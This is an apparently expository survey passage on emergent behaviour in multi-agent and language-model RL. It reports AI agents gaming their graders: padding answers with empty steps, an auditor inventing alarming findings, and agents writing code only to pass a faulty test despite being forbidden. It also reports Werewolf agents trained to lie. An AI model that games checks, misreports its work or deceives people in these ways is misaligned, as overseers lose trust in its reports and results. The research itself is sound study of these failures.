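In a two-player football scene called "pass and shoot", their PPO agents succeeded 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 84% to 87% for versions of CDS. The researchers suspected that a reward based on distance had led the agents into a poor strategy. If so, a reward that the designers had added to help produced unintended behaviour. But the MAPPO paper reports a 95% success rate in the same scene, so the result evidently depends on details of the set-up.

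To find more than one solution, the team let agents choose in sequence, with each policy receiving the actions already chosen. In a four-player version of the XOR game, 24 of the 256 combinations of actions earn a reward. Independent policies settled on one of the 24, whereas the sequential policy covered them all. This policy learns more slowly, and its agents have to communicate their choices after training as well as during it.

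In StarCraft, this method produced a strategy that the team never saw from the other PPO versions. Two marines stand still and take turns shooting at a stronger enemy. The enemy is scripted to move towards whichever unit is attacking, so it goes back and forth between them and dies without reaching either. The strategy is emergent because the agents get no specific reward for taking turns. Whether it is also an environment exploit depends on whether one regards the enemy's script as a flaw or as part of the game.

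### The stag hunt

The two solutions in the XOR game are equally good. In other games one is much better for everyone, and training still finds the worse one. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, again with Wu as last author, studied such a case at the suggestion of Bowen Baker from the hide-and-seek team. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare, with these payoffs:

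| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | −10 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 1 |

When both hunters hunt stag, they are in an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone. A hunter who switched to hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, because a hunter who switched to stag alone would get −10 instead of 1.

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting stag gives an average reward of $4p - 10(1-p) = 14p - 10$, and hunting hare gives $3p + (1-p) = 2p + 1$. Stag is better only if $p$ is above 11/12. When both learners start below that, each one's best response is to hunt hare more often, which makes stag worse for the other. With random starting probabilities, both start below 11/12 (11/12)² of the time, or 84%, so ordinary training reaches the stag equilibrium at most 16% of the time. If the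 penalty for hunting stag alone were 100 instead of 10, it would do so at most 2% of the time.

There is no bug here, and the payoffs correctly rank cooperation highest. A designer who wanted cooperation would still usually get two hare hunters.

Reward randomisation addresses this by first training the agents on different payoffs. Suppose the lone stag hunter receives 2 instead of −10. The expected payoff is then $2p + 2$ for stag and still $2p + 1$ for hare, so stag is better whatever the partner does, and both learners come to choose it almost every time. When the true payoffs return, $p$ is already above 11/12, so neither learner gains by switching to hare.

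A designer doesn't need to know which change to the payoffs will work, because the program draws many sets of payoffs at random and trains a pair of agents on each. It then scores every pair on the true payoffs and trains the best pair further on the true payoffs. For the stag hunt, Tang and colleagues prove that $N$ random games include a success with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$, which is over 99% for ten games, however harsh the original penalty. In larger games, the program keeps the list of events that earn reward and changes only how much each is worth.

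They tried this in a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. The two players can trap prey together, but the larger player can eat the smaller one at any moment. In an "aggressive" setting, where an agent is rewarded for mass it eats and not penalized for mass it loses, the method scored 8.9. Running ordinary PPO many times in parallel scored 3.3, and PPO with a bonus for novelty scored 3.2. The new method's agents hunted cooperatively about twice a game, a strategy neither PPO approach found.

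Cooperative hunting accounted for only part of the gain. In another strategy, called "Perpetual", an agent splits off part of itself for its partner to eat, and the partner later returns the favour. Tang and colleagues had removed the penalty for losing mass to encourage interaction, so agents could earn reward repeatedly from the same mass. The best agents combined this with hunting. The researchers present Perpetual as a surprising emergent strategy, but if the score was meant to measure growth, it is reward hacking. In the standard setting, where lost mass does count against an agent, the method's lead was far smaller, at 4.3 against 3.8 and 2.8.

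### Partners with preferences of their own

A human partner may not be trying to maximise the score. In one Overcooked kitchen, onion soup is the most efficient dish, so agents trained only with score-maximising partners learn to cook nothing else. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agents ruin it by adding onions. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, co-supervised by Wu, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) addressed this by giving some training partners a hidden random reward, for example for handling tomatoes, while the other player still pursued the game's score. They used MAPPO to train a final agent with a varied pool of these biased partners and ordinary ones. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, the agent scored 277.9, against at most 23.3 for three earlier methods. In a trial with 60 volunteers across five kitchens, people who played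 freely and then ranked the agents by helpfulness clearly preferred the new one. When they played for points, it scored 382.5 in the kitchen with the most varied orders, against at most 323.5 for the others, but had no clear advantage in two simpler kitchens. The designers still have to list the events that a partner might care about, so the training may not prepare an agent for a preference they didn't think of.

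## From games to language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

The agents in hide-and-seek and StarCraft began with random moves and learned everything they could do from reward. A large language model has already learned from huge amounts of human text before it plays its first game. It can often describe a good strategy but doesn't necessarily follow it.

*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of GPT-4 on rock-paper-scissors. Wu was one of the paper's two joint advisers. The team asked GPT-4 100 times to work out the best strategy and then play. Each time, it correctly answered that it should choose at random with equal probability. But its actual choices clearly favoured rock, so an opponent who always played paper would win more often than they lost. The researchers attribute this bias to the model's training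 text.

### Werewolf

Werewolf is a party game about hidden roles. In the seven-player version the team used, two players are Werewolves and know each other's roles. The other five players, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, know only their own roles. Each night the Werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. Each day the survivors speak in turn and then vote someone out. The village side wins by removing both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they make up half of the survivors.

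Being predictable also hurts players in Werewolf. On the first night the Werewolves know nothing about the others, so they should pick a victim at random. An agent that relied on the language model alone favoured player 0, so a Doctor who always protected player 0 would often have saved the victim.

The team's solution was to have the language model suggest actions and a separate network choose between them. Before each action, the language model sorts what the agent has heard into facts, probable truths and probable lies, and guesses every player's role. It then proposes three strategically different actions. For a Werewolf about to speak, these might be accusing the likely Seer, casting suspicion on someone else and saying little.

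The choosing network is a small RL policy. An embedding model converts the situation and each proposal from text into separate lists of numbers. The policy scores each proposal by how well its numbers match those of the situation, and picks higher-scoring proposals more often. The proposals can be any sentences, because the policy needs no fixed set of moves.

The researchers trained this policy with MAPPO and left the language model unchanged. The policy received a reward of 100 for a win and -100 for a loss, with smaller rewards for events such as a successful kill. Its training partners included earlier versions of itself and language-model agents with prescribed styles, such as a quiet follower or an aggressive accuser. After training, the Werewolves chose each possible first victim about equally often. The Doctor protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, up from 62%. The team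 considers self-protection the best choice because anyone else might be a Werewolf.

The team also recruited 160 people to play with the agents. When one player joined six humans, that player's win rates were:

| Side | Language model alone | Trained agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 29% | 36% | 38% |
| Werewolf | 54% | 67% | 66% |
| Overall | 42% | 52% | 52% |

Each figure for a single side comes from 100 games and is uncertain by 5 to 8 percentage points. The trained agent therefore played about as well as an average volunteer, even though the humans knew which player was the AI. The volunteers were not experts.

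The trained agents lie when they play Werewolf. In one game, a Werewolf that spoke last claimed to be the Seer, since nobody else had, and accused an innocent player. Another Werewolf voted against a teammate who was already under suspicion, to look trustworthy. This goes further than the 2017 deception task, where the agents only withheld information. But the rules of Werewolf require deception, and the designers told some of the training partners to pretend to be Villagers, so the team was deliberately training the agents to lie.

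The reward has no term for lying, so the agents' learned choice of when to bluff is emergent. The lies themselves came from the language model, which could already propose them before RL training.

Some behaviour was unintended. Werewolf agents occasionally revealed their role in the discussion, apparently because the model had just reasoned as a Werewolf and then had to speak as someone else. Others lied inconsistently, claiming to be the Doctor one day and saying the next that they knew nothing about the night. Both mistakes tend to lose games, and the team reports that choosing among several proposals made them less common.

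In their impact statement, Xu and colleagues acknowledge concerns about deceiving participants and about misuse. They warned the volunteers that the AI might lie, and they argue that the agent works only in a text version of Werewolf and could help people recognise manipulation. The claim that it works only in Werewolf is weak, because they also say the approach should carry over to other negotiation games with different prompts, and because the choosing network raised GPT-4's win rate from 23% to 35% although the team had trained it with a different language model.

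### Training the language model itself

The choosing network can only pick from what the language model proposes. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), Xu, Gu and colleagues, including Wu, trained the language model as well, using the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The model first plays against itself and produces many statements. A program groups similar ones, so that different ways of claiming to be the Seer, for example, count as one move. This turns an unlimited range of sentences into a short menu, and the team can then apply counterfactual regret minimisation, a method known from poker programs. For each move $a$, it keeps a running total:

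$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u(a) - u(\sigma_t)$$

Here $u(a)$ is the result the move would have brought and $u(\sigma_t)$ is the result of the current strategy. If claiming to be the Seer would win 60% of games and the current strategy wins 50%, the total for that move rises by 0.1. The strategy then uses moves with high totals more often. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the language model to prefer the kinds of statements this strategy favours, and start again with the new model.

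In the first round, the model sometimes revealed its role in its statements as a Werewolf. In later rounds it stopped doing this and began to invent results of Seer checks and to shift suspicion from its teammate to others. The first version won 54% of games as the Werewolves against the final version, the second won 63% and the third won 73%. The gain over the 2023 agent is less certain, at 50% against 47% overall, because each figure has an uncertainty of about 10 points.

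In the 2023 work, a separate network learned when to lie, and removing it left an ordinary language model. The 2025 follow-up trained the language model's own weights, so the skill is stored in the model itself. The experiments cover only Werewolf, so they don't show whether the model also became more willing to lie elsewhere.

### Padding an answer to raise its score

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), with Wu as corresponding author, also found a clear case of reward hacking while training language models to solve mathematics problems. The simplest reward checks whether the final answer is correct, but it gives little information about which steps helped. The team therefore added a process reward model, a second language model that rates each step of a solution between 0 and 1.

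The model being trained learned to raise its total rating by writing more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote five sensible steps rated between 0.93 and 0.98, then added steps made up of a single word or an emoji. The rating model gave some of these only 0.12 to 0.20, but every rating was positive and the model could add any number of steps. The total passed 146, of which the five sensible steps contributed less than 5.

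The rating model's training probably contributed. To label a step, the team had a language model continue the solution from that point eight times, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. An empty step can easily pass this test because it does no harm to the solution so far.

The researchers tried two changes to the reward. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each rating and sets anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step with a rating of 0.95 earns nothing and one with 0.2 loses 0.7, so extra steps can never raise the total. "Delta" pays for each step its own rating minus the next one's:

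$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full rating, and the last step earns only the reward for a correct answer. If a four-step solution has ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before its last step, the rewards from these ratings are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. They add up to 0.9, the rating of the first step, and inserting more steps later would not change that total. The rewards from any later rated step onward add up to that step's rating, so the model still learns which steps are good.

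The results below show the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on the MATH benchmark. "Likeliest" means the model always output the most probable next piece of text, and "sampled" means it drew the next piece at random according to its probabilities.

| Reward during training | Likeliest | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No RL training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
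| Correct answer and step ratings | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| The same with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| The same with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| The same with both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The unmodified step ratings left the model worse than before training, even at an early stage, before accuracy fell further. Clip and Delta removed the damage. With them, accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with the answer check alone, so the step ratings added little for this model. Length penalties, an existing remedy, could still favour some kinds of repetition over correct solutions.

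Reward hacking has since appeared in newer models and less clear-cut tasks. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When the reward scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A reward that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. The researchers also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour to keep false alarms rare. Clip and Delta would probably not have helped, because they stop small rewards from accumulating, and the auditor was inflating a single judgement.

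### Larger training systems

Wu's group has since built systems for training language models on a larger scale. AReaL (2025), which *OpenForgeRL* (2026) cites with Wu as last author, has some machines generate answers while others update the model, so that neither set has to wait for the other. Some answers therefore come from a slightly outdated model. PPO relies on fresh data, so AReaL includes a version modified to handle these older answers. *Relax* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL. ASearcher (2025) applies such training to agents that search for information over many steps. *TRACE* (2026) cites it by its title, *Beyond Ten Turns*, and also lists Wu as last author. This work is mainly about efficiency and capability.

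In the KrASIA interview, Wu emphasises learning by exploration and describes future agents that infer what people want from vague instructions and work in teams under a master agent. Such agents would have more opportunity to behave in ways nobody specified, because one agent can misjudge what a person wants and its teammates may build on the mistake.

### Cheating in teams of language models

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School, who has no part in Wu's work, shows in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) how cheating on tests can spread through such a team. In 17 experiments, Vaid gave programming problems to 20,111 language-model agents from six models, all with fixed weights. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code failed, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report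 the fault.

Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code, labelled with whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The effect depended on the model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

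Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents also cheated without a planted example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by showing that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it, and the evidence supports both. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that permission mattered. But when an AI reviewer replaced the automated check and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat still went on to cheat, possibly because seeing the code was enough.

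In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. The overall share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. These figures measure how far a cheat spreads once an agent has started it. Cheating does not always spread, since no agent cheated on the networks' second problem.

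### Which behaviours training strengthens

Vaid's agents did not learn in the RL sense, because their weights never changed. Training can make a habit permanent, even when the reward does not depend on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model where the reward depended only on answer quality. A second trait became more common if it tended to accompany good answers, and rarer if it tended to accompany poor ones. If no answer showed the trait at the start, its frequency could not change.

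The paper uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is the trait, $w$ the reward and $\bar{w}$ the average reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and that 60% of polite answers are correct but only 40% of blunt ones. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to the reward it earns, with 1 for a correct answer, the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward 0.5. The share of polite answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%, although nobody rewarded politeness.

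Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring such pressures in real training. The researchers want to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause.

Such pressures might strengthen a model's tendency to work out what would earn a high reward and act on it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat that circled a harbour collecting points was hacking its reward without any concept of reward, whereas a model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it. The essay *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. With 100 kinds of task, a trick that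 works in only one of them helps in about 1% of episodes, while reasoning about the reward could help in all of them. In the essay's toy model, enough variety causes reward-seeking to become dominant even when it is very unlikely at the start, and each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while another authority wanted something else. Later versions followed the grader more. vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

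Varied layouts also mattered in hide-and-seek, where all six strategies appeared only in the fully randomised arena. The two results may be connected, since variety makes narrow tricks less useful in both cases, but nobody has tested this. An important difference is that a hide-and-seek agent had no grader to reason about, so variety could not push it towards pleasing one.

### Simulated agents and language models compared

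None of these studies directly compares simulated agents with language models, so the following comparisons are inferences too. The clearest difference is how much the agents know at the start. The seekers in hide-and-seek needed about 380 million games to go from random movement to box surfing. Vaid's agents could already program, and many cheated after reading a single example. In the *Trait Hitchhiking* toy model, training can't strengthen a behaviour that never appears. If the same is true of language models, they start with far more behaviours that training can strengthen, including some their designers don't want.

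The agents also exploit different things. In hide-and-seek they exploited flaws in the simulated world, and the score remained accurate. Gao's model, Rosu and Wang's auditor and Vaid's agents exploited the way their work was graded. The difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the agents. A simulator can calculate exactly whether a hider is visible, but nobody has a formula for a useful step of reasoning or a sound investigation, so designers rely on approximate tests and ratings. Gao's results fit this explanation, because training on the exact check of the final answer caused no comparable collapse.

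In self-play, a trick that earns reward changes the weights, which every copy of the agent shares. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread through text that agents read. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Clearing the record might therefore remove much of the habit, without the retraining that a habit in the weights calls for. A cheat that spread through text could also enter the weights if developers trained new models on work that a faulty check had accepted.

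The researchers learned of box surfing only when they saw it. The hiders learned to lock the boxes but could not tell anyone why. Language-model agents can describe a fault, as Claude did, and another model can review their code. In Vaid's teams, warnings helped most when they came early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% still cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if the check had already accepted it. People can also read an agent's written reasoning, where the Werewolf agents often planned a lie before telling it. Vaid cautions, however, that such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour.
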